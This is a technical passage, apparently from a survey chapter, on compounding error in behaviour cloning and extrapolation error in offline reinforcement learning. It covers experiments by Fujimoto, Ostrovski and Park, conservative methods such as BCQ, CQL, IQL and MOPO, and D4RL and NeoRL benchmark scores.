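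Under these conditions, DAgger loses much of its theoretical advantage. Foster and colleagues construct problems with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every method loses on the order of $H/n$, even if it can query the expert and every mistake is easy to repair. Interaction can still help in other cases, such as when the expert's first action is hard to imitate but its consequences are easy to correct.

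Their experiments varied the length of the task. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and in the Atari game Beamrider, the loss relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon once the rewards were rescaled to a constant total. The copy had the same network architecture as the expert, which ensured that it could represent the expert's policy. In a third task, closing open brackets in the right order, the loss did increase with length. Longer sequences required a more complex expert, so $\ln|\Pi|$ was effectively growing.

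### Continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for actions such as steering angles and motor forces. They consider systems that look easy to control. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out exponentially both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error that a good learner can achieve in the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations. There are systems of this kind in which every learner that returns a simple policy has an error in use of at least

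$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. "Simple" means that the policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and adds at most a fixed kind of noise. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 131 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The theorem covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning, because knowing the rewards doesn't help.

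The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. In both, the expert keeps a certain deviation at zero, so the data does not show how to react when it isn't zero. Suppose a copy matches the expert's recorded behaviour and responds to the deviation with strength $k$. For one choice of the paper's parameter, each step multiplies the deviation by $1.4 + k$ in the first system and by $-0.9 + k$ in the second. The experts use $k = -1.4$ and $k = 0.9$ respectively, which removes the deviation in one step. The learner cannot distinguish the systems from the demonstrations, so it has to use the same $k$ for both. The best compromise is $k = -0.25$, with which the deviation grows in size by 15% per step in either system. An initial error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Taking no action would be safe, but it would not match the expert's recorded actions.

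Foster and colleagues' result, unlike this one, assumes that the copy can match the expert's action exactly in most states. This is a reasonable goal with a limited number of discrete actions, but a continuous action, such as a steering angle, is almost never learned exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. With $n$ exact samples the error can be as small as $1/n$, yet the probability of a mismatch is still 1. The copy then disagrees with the expert at the first step, so a bound based on the probability of any disagreement is useless. Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could grow exponentially.

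With continuous actions, the important factor is therefore how strongly the system amplifies small errors under the copy's control. Foster and colleagues saw no growth with the horizon in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The theorem proves that some systems are hard, but it doesn't show that a typical robot is one of them. The situation can be worse if the system is unstable without control. In some such systems, errors double at every step up to a limit, whatever policy the learner returns.

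For stable systems, more complex policies can help. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard system and found that the cloned policy's error in use rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than all the learned policies because the system dampened their effects. Diffusion policies, which generate actions from a flexible probability distribution, did better than ordinary cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time and carries them out without reacting to deviations, also did better. The system's stability can reduce deviations within a chunk, and the error with chunking did not grow exponentially.

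### Broader demonstrations

Better data can also keep the error from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of ordinary cloning grows at most linearly with the horizon if the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction and the expert brings the system back from small disturbances. Adding random noise to the expert's actions can spread the states this way in systems where the actions influence every part of the state. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, the noise gives the learner examples of how to respond to deviations.

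Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, tested a method called RAIL on four simulated robots. To broaden coverage with data that is easier to collect than expert demonstrations, RAIL adds recordings of mediocre and even random policies. A second network estimates the probability $d$ that a recorded state and action came from the expert, and cloning gives each example the weight $d/(1-d)$. An example with $d = 0.9$ thus counts 81 times as much as one with $d = 0.1$. Yoon and Seo added random noise to the state while the policies were acting, and compared RAIL with methods including Stable BC, which trains the policy to dampen deviations, and CCIL, which generates corrective examples from a learned model of the environment. The table gives average scores over 10 runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

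| Robot | Cloning, no noise | Cloning, strongest noise | Stable BC, strongest noise | CCIL, strongest noise | RAIL, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95.0 | 10.5 | 47.0 | 53.7 | 62.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 92.4 | 6.0 | 19.5 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Walker2d | 109.3 | 1.3 | 24.4 | 22.7 | 48.6 |
| Ant | 92.9 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 38.7 |

Without noise, all four methods scored within about two points of each other, so compounding error was not a serious problem for cloning until the environment changed. The noise changes the environment and also pushes the policy into states that the expert's data lacks, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. RAIL's lead reflects its additional data as well as its weighting. In a further test, Yoon and Seo found that a broad set of extra recordings, including random behaviour, worked better than a narrower set of nearly expert quality.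 RAIL still lost between a third and more than half of its score under the strongest noise.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

The guarantee for log loss fails if the learner's model is too simple to represent the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that querying the expert can make up for this. An expert's policy can be very complex even if its Q-values are simple, because the expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions or react to details that don't affect the outcome. In value-based imitation, the learner therefore has a set of candidate value functions that includes the expert's, but it never observes rewards.

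The OVI algorithm learns the decisions in order. For each one, it runs the policy learned so far, asks the expert for an action in the states it reaches, and alternates between two updates. The first finds the candidate value function that rates the expert's actions highest relative to the learner's. The second shifts the learner towards actions with high values under that function. The number of expert queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and doesn't depend on the complexity of the expert's policy, but halving the permitted loss multiplies it by 16.

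Viano and colleagues compared a simplified version of OVI with cloning and DAgger on four standard control tasks. The expert's network had 64 units per layer, and the learners' had between 2 and 64. Each method received either 10 expert trajectories or 10 rounds of labels, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but worse with fewer, while OVI performed well even with two. In a separate synthetic problem, OVI matched the expert's return without its trajectories becoming more similar to the expert's.

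The same freedom to deviate is a problem when the learner has only logged data, because the learner may reach states from which the demonstrations don't show how to continue. Viano and colleagues prove that for some tasks with two decisions and only two candidate value functions, any offline learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. OVI solves these tasks by asking the expert one question, in a state that the expert's demonstrations never reach.

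## Experiments that isolate extrapolation error

Unlike behaviour cloning, methods based on Q-values need value estimates for actions that are missing from the logged data. Researchers have used simulators to study how errors in these estimates harm the learned policy. In a simulator, they can change one part of the learning process at a time and then run the policy to measure its true return.

### How the maximum turns random errors into overestimates

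Many offline methods build on Q-learning, which estimates the values of the best possible policy by bootstrapping from the highest estimate in the next state. The target for $Q(s,a)$ is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum is taken over every action, including those the behaviour policy never took in $s'$. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the maximum tends to select an overestimated action, and bootstrapping then passes the error on to earlier states. The small clinic's wrong guess about large cuts spread in the same way, with no trial to correct it.

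As in the earlier bandit example, the errors can be zero on average and still have this effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives an example in which all actions in a state are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With ten actions, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 too high. The average excess grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives values of about 0.85 for three options and about 2 for thirty.

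Suppose this recurs at every step with a discount factor of 0.99. If $B_k$ is the average overestimate of the best action's value after $k$ rounds, then

$$B_k = 1.54 + 0.99\,B_{k-1}, \qquad B_k \to \frac{1.54}{1-0.99} = 154.$$

After 100 rounds the bias is about 98, while the highest possible return is 100 if each reward is at most 1. The calculation unrealistically assumes that errors are drawn independently in every round, but some bias remains without independence. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the errors of $m$ actions add up to zero and their average square is $C$, the maximum is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$ too high. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this lower bound is 0.33.

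Overestimates can change the ranking of the actions only if they differ between actions, and logged data makes them differ. Suppose the records contain one of the ten actions so often that its estimate is exact, while the other nine keep their random errors. Although no other action is better, the learner chooses the recorded action only if all nine errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

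Van Hasselt and colleagues found that a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network, made large overestimates in Atari video games even though it could act and correct its errors. Their remedy, Double DQN, chooses the best action with the current network and takes that action's value from an older copy. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that this only partly reduces the bias. Double DQN also does not solve the problem of missing data, since both networks may make the same error in valuing an action that is absent from the data.

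### A second learner with the same data

The experiment that became the turning point for offline learning came from Fujimoto and colleagues in 2019. Researchers called algorithms such as DQN "off-policy" because in principle they can learn from anybody's data. In practice, they had mostly learned from data that they had recently collected themselves. Fujimoto and colleagues took this advantage away from DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and they made three datasets:

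- **Final buffer:** A DDPG learner practised for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions, and the dataset contained everything it had experienced.
- **Concurrent:** One learner practised for a million steps with weaker noise. A second learner trained alongside it on the same stored transitions, but never acted.
- **Imitation:** A fully trained policy acted as the expert and produced a million transitions.

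In all three cases, the learner without access to the robot did much worse than the policy that had collected the data. The concurrent case is the most informative because both learners used the same algorithm and the same data. The data was evidently good enough for the learner with access to the robot to learn from, but the learner without access still fell far behind in every trial. The data included the results of the first learner's own mistakes, but it contained less information about the other actions whose value the second learner overestimated.

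The second learner's value estimates were unstable or grew without limit, while the first learner's remained stable. The second learner's estimates were unstable even with the varied data in the final buffer. With the expert's data, the second learner assigned higher values to actions the expert would not have taken, soon chose those actions, and failed to learn the task.

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related factors, which the small clinic illustrates. First, the data may be absent, as with the large cuts at a high INR. Second, the recorded outcomes may be unrepresentative, since six patients with small cuts are too few to estimate reliably how often a small cut works. Third, training gives most weight to the most common records, so the network may fit the 980 small raises well and the 20 large ones poorly. Giving the rare records more weight would help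 with the third factor but can't replace missing data.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti et al., 2019), a follow-up, repeated the test on nine Atari games, where the actions are discrete. A single, partly trained DQN produced 10 million transitions per game, with some random actions mixed in. DQN and two variants performed poorly when trained on this data, and even the best of them, QR-DQN, generally scored below the noisy policy that had produced it. Falls in score coincided with diverging value estimates. The most successful method, BCQ, only considers actions that are likely under the behaviour policy, and its estimates were stable.

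These results seemed to contradict work by Agarwal and colleagues, who had found that standard algorithms do about as well offline as online on Atari. But their dataset held the complete training history of a DQN, with 50 million transitions collected by many successive policies. The two studies differ in both the amount and the variety of data, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which mattered more.

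### More data of the same kind

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, tested the effect of the amount of data separately. They trained a standard algorithm on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and varied the number of transitions. More data didn't solve the problem, as it should have if the cause were ordinary overfitting. The true returns were negative while the estimated values were enormous. If an expert never makes a certain mistake, adding more of the expert's transitions doesn't show how bad that mistake is.

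They also compared datasets of a million transitions from different behaviour policies. A standard algorithm often did well on data from a completely random policy but failed on data from a nearly optimal one. Random data is a worse guide to good behaviour, but it contains all actions equally often, so the learner has no unfamiliar actions to overestimate. In a small grid world, Kumar and colleagues traced how errors spread when the behaviour policy mostly walked to one corner but the learner had to find a route to another. Bootstrapping carried large errors from rarely visited squares into well-covered ones.

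This supports the earlier theory that coverage matters more than the number of records, although a random policy may never reach the important states in long tasks.

### Paired active and passive learners

The experiments so far do not show whether bootstrapping causes the failure or only makes it worse. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tried to separate the effects of the data, the learning objective and the neural network. Their design extends the concurrent experiment and was inspired by a 1963 study of vision in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. An active Double DQN learner plays an Atari game, and a passive one trains on the same batches in the same order. At the start, the two differ only in their random initial weights.

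Across 57 games, the passive learner generally did much worse than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two learners preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states on average. But the passive learner strongly and increasingly overestimated some values in only about 12 games, so this overestimation can't explain all the failures.

To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive learner the active learner's targets. The passive learner no longer overestimated values relative to the active learner, but the gap in performance narrowed only slightly. In another version, they copied a trained network, froze the original and trained the copy on data the original generated. The copy started with the same good policy that generated its data, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. This also happened when they replaced Q-learning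 with ordinary regression on the observed returns, which uses neither bootstrapping nor a maximum over actions during training.

The failure is possible because the policy still chooses the action with the highest estimated return. Regression on observed returns can be accurate for recorded actions and wrong for others. If an unrecorded action gets the highest estimate, the policy takes it and may reach a state where its estimates are even less reliable. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a flexible network that generalises wrongly from data with gaps, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it.

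Their other tests support this explanation:

| Change | Effect on the passive learner's disadvantage |
|---|---|
| More random actions by the active learner | Smaller |
| Randomness in the game instead of the policy | Little change |
| Larger store of past transitions | Somewhat smaller, but still substantial |
| More training updates on the same data | Larger |
| 10–20% of the data from the passive learner's own play | Much smaller |
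| Half of the data from its own play | None |
| Wider networks, in simple control tasks | Smaller |
| Deeper networks, in simple control tasks | Larger |
| Passive training of the last layer only, with the other layers shared | None |

Randomness in the game helped less than randomness in the policy because it doesn't add new actions to the data. The result for the learner's own play shows that it helps a learner to try actions and correct its errors. The last row suggests that training a simple linear model on good features can be safe even when training a full network isn't, but the passive learner took those features from a learner that had chosen its own actions.

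Both learners receive identical data, so any difference between them must have another cause, and the experimenters can test the possible causes one by one. Such tests give stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between diverging values and low scores. The experiments don't show how often the same failure occurs outside these games.

### Larger datasets and newer networks

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data and larger networks solve the problem. It used up to a billion generated transitions for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, a thousand times more than usual. Behaviour cloning and three standard offline reinforcement learning methods often stopped improving far below full success, and all four methods failed completely at a task with eight cubes. Networks with up to 591 million parameters helped on some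 tasks but did not solve them.

Actions missing from the data are an unlikely explanation here. Park and colleagues left out goals that would have required the policy to generalise beyond the data, and the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects when trained on data from the same scripts. They suspected that the number of consecutive bootstraps was the cause and tested this with a simulated combination lock. The lock has up to 4,096 states in a row, with two actions in each. The correct action leads to the next state, and the wrong one leads back to the start. The data covers both actions evenly in every state.

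Ordinary DQN bootstraps after every step, so in the longest lock an estimate passes through 4,096 bootstraps from the end to the start. A variant that adds up 64 recorded rewards before each bootstrap reduces this to 64. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN had much larger errors in its Q-values, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. The errors increased with the distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

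This complicates the conclusion of Ostrovski and colleagues, who observed failure without bootstrapping when the data had gaps. Park and colleagues observed that bootstrapping errors accumulate without any gaps, so either problem can occur alone. Bootstrapping less often also improved results on many of the robot tasks, though no method mastered all four. However, it requires adding up recorded rewards over many steps, which assumes that the recorded actions were nearly optimal over that stretch.

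Other studies changed the network itself. Many current networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each hidden layer, limiting how extreme the estimates can become. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that adding it to the Q-network of an existing offline method made training faster and more stable on two robot datasets, with three runs each. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) helps explain this by showing theoretically that layer normalisation, together with a penalty on large weights, can stabilise bootstrapping on data from another policy.

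But limiting the estimates doesn't ensure that the recorded actions get the highest estimates. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) points out that the outputs of common networks tend to continue in a straight line beyond their data. Suppose the estimated value at the clinic's second visit rises from 0.5 for no dose change to 0.6 for a 10% increase, the largest in the records. A straight line gives a 60% increase a value of 1.1, more than the largest possible reward.

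The same paper trained Q-networks on recorded actions only and then looked for the actions with the highest estimates. In a Hopper dataset, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum possible size, while those with the highest estimates averaged 95% without layer normalisation and 94% with it. In three other datasets, the recorded actions averaged 81–84% and those with the highest estimates 98–99%, with or without normalisation. Extreme actions may sometimes be good, so these figures show how far the actions with the highest estimates are from the recorded ones, but not how large the errors are.

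Repeated training on the same data also remains a problem for newer networks, at least online. In *R2R2* (2026), a learner with layer normalisation scored lower with 20 updates per step of experience than with one. The passive learners also got worse with more updates, but this learner could still collect new data, so the cause may differ.

### Conditions that the simulators leave out

In all these offline experiments, the policy acts in the same simulator that produced the data. The failures are therefore due to policy-induced shift and the learning method, and the experiments can't show what environment shift would add.

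The behaviour policies are also unusually easy to learn from, because most are neural networks or scripts whose choices depend only on the recorded state and random noise. A clinician may act on information that isn't in the record. For example, if clinicians order large dose increases mainly for patients they trust to take their tablets regularly, and those patients do better at any dose, the records will make large increases look better than they are. This bias is not extrapolation error, and neither more coverage nor a better network would remove it.

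The clinical problem may be easier in some ways. Petch and colleagues' warfarin model has seven possible dose changes, so a learner can't drift towards ever more extreme actions as it can with motor forces. But failures are harder to detect in a clinic. An experimenter can run a few simulated episodes and see that an estimate of 154 is absurd, whereas a clinic with a moderate overestimate, such as 0.8 instead of 0.5, has no true value to compare it with until it treats patients.

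## Benchmark comparisons of conservative learning methods

Q-learning without constraints fails on data with gaps, and developers have responded with conservative methods for neural networks. Most belong to one of four families, and one transition from the small clinic's records shows how they differ. A patient with a low INR got a large dose increase, the next INR was high, and the reward was 0. As before, at a high INR the learner correctly values the small cut, which was recorded six times, at 0.5 and wrongly values the large cut, which was never recorded, at 0.8. Ordinary Q-learning uses the higher value, so it moves the value of the large increase towards $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ instead of the correct target, $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

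### Keeping actions near the data

BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) comes from the same 2019 paper by Fujimoto and colleagues that named extrapolation error. It trains a generative model $G$, a network that produces actions resembling the recorded ones for a given state. A second network $\xi$ may adjust each proposed action by at most $\Phi$, as Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *NeoRL*, summarise it. The learner considers only these candidates:

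$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi(s,a_i)} Q\big(s,\, a_i + \xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a_i \sim G(s), \quad |\xi| \le \Phi.$$

Suppose the six small cuts were all close to 10%. The generative model might then produce cuts of 8%, 10% and 12%. If $\Phi$ is 2 percentage points, the candidates lie between 6% and 14%. A 30% cut can't enter the target, however high its Q-value, so the target is about $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. With a single candidate and $\Phi = 0$, BCQ becomes behaviour cloning.

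TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, needs no generative model. It takes TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and adds an imitation term to the objective of the policy network:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,w\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big], \qquad w = \frac{c}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)| \text{ in the batch}}.$$

The first term favours actions with high estimates, and the second favours the recorded action $a$. Dividing by the average value keeps the balance the same if all rewards are multiplied by ten. Fujimoto and Gu set $c = 2.5$.

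In an example update, a small cut is 1 step and a large cut is 2, and the estimated value rises linearly from 0.5 for the small cut to 0.8 for the large one. If the average value in the batch is 1, the policy maximises $2.5\,(0.2 + 0.3x) - (x-1)^2$, which gives a cut of $x = 1.375$ steps. Its estimated value is 0.61 and the target is 0.55. The imitation term has removed more than half of the error. A larger $c$ would let the policy move further towards the large cut.

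### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and other colleagues published in 2020, changes the training of the Q-network instead. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its loss as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \mathcal{T}^\pi Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

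The first term is the usual squared Bellman error. The second lowers the values of actions that the current policy would choose, and the third raises the values of recorded actions. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. (In practice, the second term is usually the logarithm of $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which depends mostly on the highest values.)

At a high INR, the policy currently selects the large cut, but the data contains only the small one. With $\alpha = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, the first update lowers the large cut's estimate from 0.8 to 0.7 and raises the small cut's from 0.5 to 0.6. The second lowers the large cut's estimate to 0.6 and raises the small cut's to only 0.69, because the Bellman error now pulls it back slightly. The policy then switches to the small cut, the second and third terms cancel, and the small cut's estimate returns towards 0.5. If it falls below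 0.6, the policy switches back and the loss lowers the large cut's estimate again.

CQL's guarantee is that it underestimates values, but only in a particular sense. If every action has its own estimate and appears in the data, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{T}^\pi Q(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

At a low INR, the clinicians made a small raise in 98% of cases and a large raise in 2%. If the policy chooses each half of the time and $\alpha = 0.01$, the value of the large raise falls by $0.01 \times (25-1) = 0.24$, while that of the small raise increases by 0.005. Averaged over the policy's actions, the value always falls, by $\alpha\sum_a (\pi-b)^2/b$, which is 0.118 here.

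The lower bound therefore applies to the value of a state under the policy, not to each action. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) describes it as a bound for every recorded action, but that is true only of a version without the third term. The bound also holds only for recorded states and requires an $\alpha$ large enough to outweigh sampling error. It doesn't guarantee a good policy, since a learner could satisfy it by assigning every state a sufficiently low value.

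### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids asking for the value of any unlogged action during training. It learns a separate state value $V(s)$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\eta - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The solution is called an expectile. With $\eta = 0.5$, it is the average value of the recorded actions. With $\eta = 0.9$, recorded actions better than $V(s)$ count nine times as much as worse ones, so $V(s)$ moves towards the best of them. The Q-network then trains on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. In the clinic's transition, all six recorded actions at a high INR have a value of 0.5, so $V$ is 0.5 and the target is 0.45. The wrong guess of 0.8 plays no part.

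Suppose half of the recorded actions in some state are worth 0.8 and half are worth 0.4. The expectile for $\eta = 0.9$ satisfies $0.9\,(0.8-V) = 0.1\,(V-0.4)$, so $V = 0.76$. To obtain a policy, IQL copies the recorded actions with weights $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. With $\beta = 3$, these weights are 1.13 and 0.34, and the policy takes the better action 77% of the time. If only 2% of the records contain the better action, $V$ is 0.46 and the policy takes that action about 6% of the time. IQL thus improves little on the behaviour policy where good actions are rare. Its policy can still produce unlogged actions in use. For example, a network that outputs a single dose can output one between two recorded doses.

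### Penalising uncertainty

The fourth family of methods estimates how uncertain each value is. SAC-N, which An and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains $N$ Q-networks from different starting weights and uses the lowest estimate. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose ten networks' estimates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02 for the small cut, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the large cut. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 0.47 for the small cut and 0.34 for the large cut, so the learner picks the small cut and the target is 0.42. With only two networks, the averages are 0.49 and 0.63, so the learner picks the large cut. The penalty disappears if all the networks make the same mistake. EDAC, from the same paper, therefore adds a term that makes the networks differ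 in how their estimates change with the action, so it needs fewer networks.

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies a penalty to a learned model of the environment. It fits several models to the logged transitions and lets the policy practise on short simulated sequences that start from logged states. Each simulated reward is reduced to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \kappa\,u(s,a),$$

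where $u$ measures the models' uncertainty. The original algorithm used the largest noise level that any model predicted. Later work often uses the standard deviation of the models' average predictions.

Suppose three models predict that a large dose cut at a high INR succeeds with probability 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and that a small cut succeeds with probability 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. The standard deviations are 0.082 and 0.016, and the penalised reward is the mean prediction minus $\kappa$ times the standard deviation. With $\kappa = 1$ the penalised rewards are 0.72 for the large cut and 0.48 for the small one, so the policy learns to make large cuts. With $\kappa = 5$ they are 0.39 and 0.42, so it learns to make small cuts. The clinic has no records it could use to choose $\kappa$.

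### D4RL, NeoRL and OGBench

Most comparisons of these methods use D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Its best-known part covers the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The "random" datasets come from an untrained policy and the "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains all the data collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data. Other parts include Adroit, which uses a robot hand and includes some human demonstrations, and AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal.

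Developers train a policy on the data, run it in the simulator and convert its average return into a score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert} - \text{return of a random policy}}.$$

In Hopper, the reference returns of −20 and 3,234 correspond to scores of 0 and 100, so a return of 1,607 gives a score of 50. Scores above 100 are possible because the reference expert is not optimal. In AntMaze, the score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal. Kim and Oh train for a million updates and average the last ten evaluations over five random seeds, which is a fairly typical procedure.

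Qin and colleagues built NeoRL because they found the data in earlier benchmarks unrealistically large and varied. They trained an online learner and kept policies with about 25%, 50% and 75% of the best return. At each level, three policies produced training sets of 99, 999 or 9,999 trajectories, and a fourth produced separate test data. Most policies had noise added to 20% of their actions. The tasks include robot control, an industrial control problem, stock trading and energy storage in buildings.

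Behaviour cloning did better than the offline reinforcement learning methods in nearly half of the tasks. Qin and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with the behaviour policy without its added noise, since a company would already be running that policy. Many methods did not clearly beat it. Recent papers often use only part of this benchmark. For instance, *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) follows earlier studies in testing only the three robots, with 1,000 trajectories each.

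OGBench is newer and tests policies that must reach a goal specified at the start of an episode. It has 85 datasets in eight types of environment, and its score is the success rate. Some tasks require a policy to combine parts of different recorded trajectories, and others involve long horizons or random transitions. The cube tasks on which all four methods failed in Park and colleagues' study of large datasets are based on this benchmark.

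### Scores by data quality

The table shows average D4RL scores for the three robots, calculated from results in the three 2026 papers that introduced CPQL, NEUBAY and UNIQ. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduced NEUBAY, which trains a policy with memory on 100 learned models, normally without a penalty.

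| Method | Reported by | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Kim and Oh | 2.4 | 24.8 | 56.1 | 62.7 |
| TD3+BC | Kim and Oh | 7.0 | 62.4 | 63.8 | 99.6 |
| CQL | Kim and Oh | 10.2 | 72.0 | 57.8 | 96.4 |
| IQL | Kim and Oh | 8.8 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 95.9 |
| CPQL | Kim and Oh | 30.5 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 106.5 |
| CQL | Ni and colleagues | 14.0 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 100.3 |
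| EDAC | Ni and colleagues | 23.4 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 110.6 |
| MOPO | Ni and colleagues | 25.9 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 95.1 |
| NEUBAY | Ni and colleagues | 31.9 | 94.0 | 79.7 | 115.0 |
| IQL | Upadhyay | – | 74.7 | 65.6 | 104.6 |
| UNIQ | Upadhyay | – | 79.0 | 70.0 | 106.5 |

Cloning does worst on random and medium-replay data, where most of the recorded actions are bad. On pure expert data, which the table omits, it averages 102 in Kim and Oh's results, compared with 100 for CQL and 105 for IQL. MOPO does better than CQL on random and medium-replay data but slightly worse on medium-expert data. A plausible reason is that varied data helps MOPO's models predict the effects of unusual actions.

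Small differences between rows mean little, because most of the older scores were copied from earlier publications. IQL averages 95.9 on medium-expert data in one paper and 104.6 in another. Over the nine datasets that both papers cover, IQL's averages differ by 4.7 points, more than UNIQ's 3.6-point advantage over IQL. Training length also differs, since EDAC's scores come from three million updates, while Kim and Oh trained CPQL for one million.

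The scores in the original papers are mainly of historical interest because each team used its own code and settings. On six AntMaze datasets, the CQL paper of 2020 reported an average of 51, against 20 for cloning. TD3+BC reached 27 in 2021, and IQL later reached 63. These were large advances at the time. The original CQL scores for the three robots also came from an older version of the data, so Kim and Oh replaced them with reruns.

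### The strength of the penalty

Ni and colleagues added a penalty like MOPO's to NEUBAY and varied its weight $\kappa$. They divided the models' disagreement by its average over the dataset to make $\kappa$ comparable between tasks. The table gives average scores, excluding tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Benchmark | $\kappa=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
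| NeoRL robots, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The effect of a penalty varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. A penalty raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54 to 106 and on its random data from 25 to 48, but the two datasets needed different weights. Heavy penalties substantially lowered the score on six of eight low-quality datasets and barely changed it on medium-expert data. This fits the theory that pessimism does little harm when the data already contains good actions. However, the comparison favours using no penalty ($\kappa = 0$), because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without one and kept them fixed when they added it.

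### Multi-step conservative Q-learning

Kim and Oh's method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ) or CPQL, tries to make CQL less sensitive to its penalty. CQL bootstraps after every step, while CPQL also uses the rewards that followed in the recorded trajectory. Its target at step $t$ is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\Big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi) + \lambda\,y_{t+1}\Big],$$

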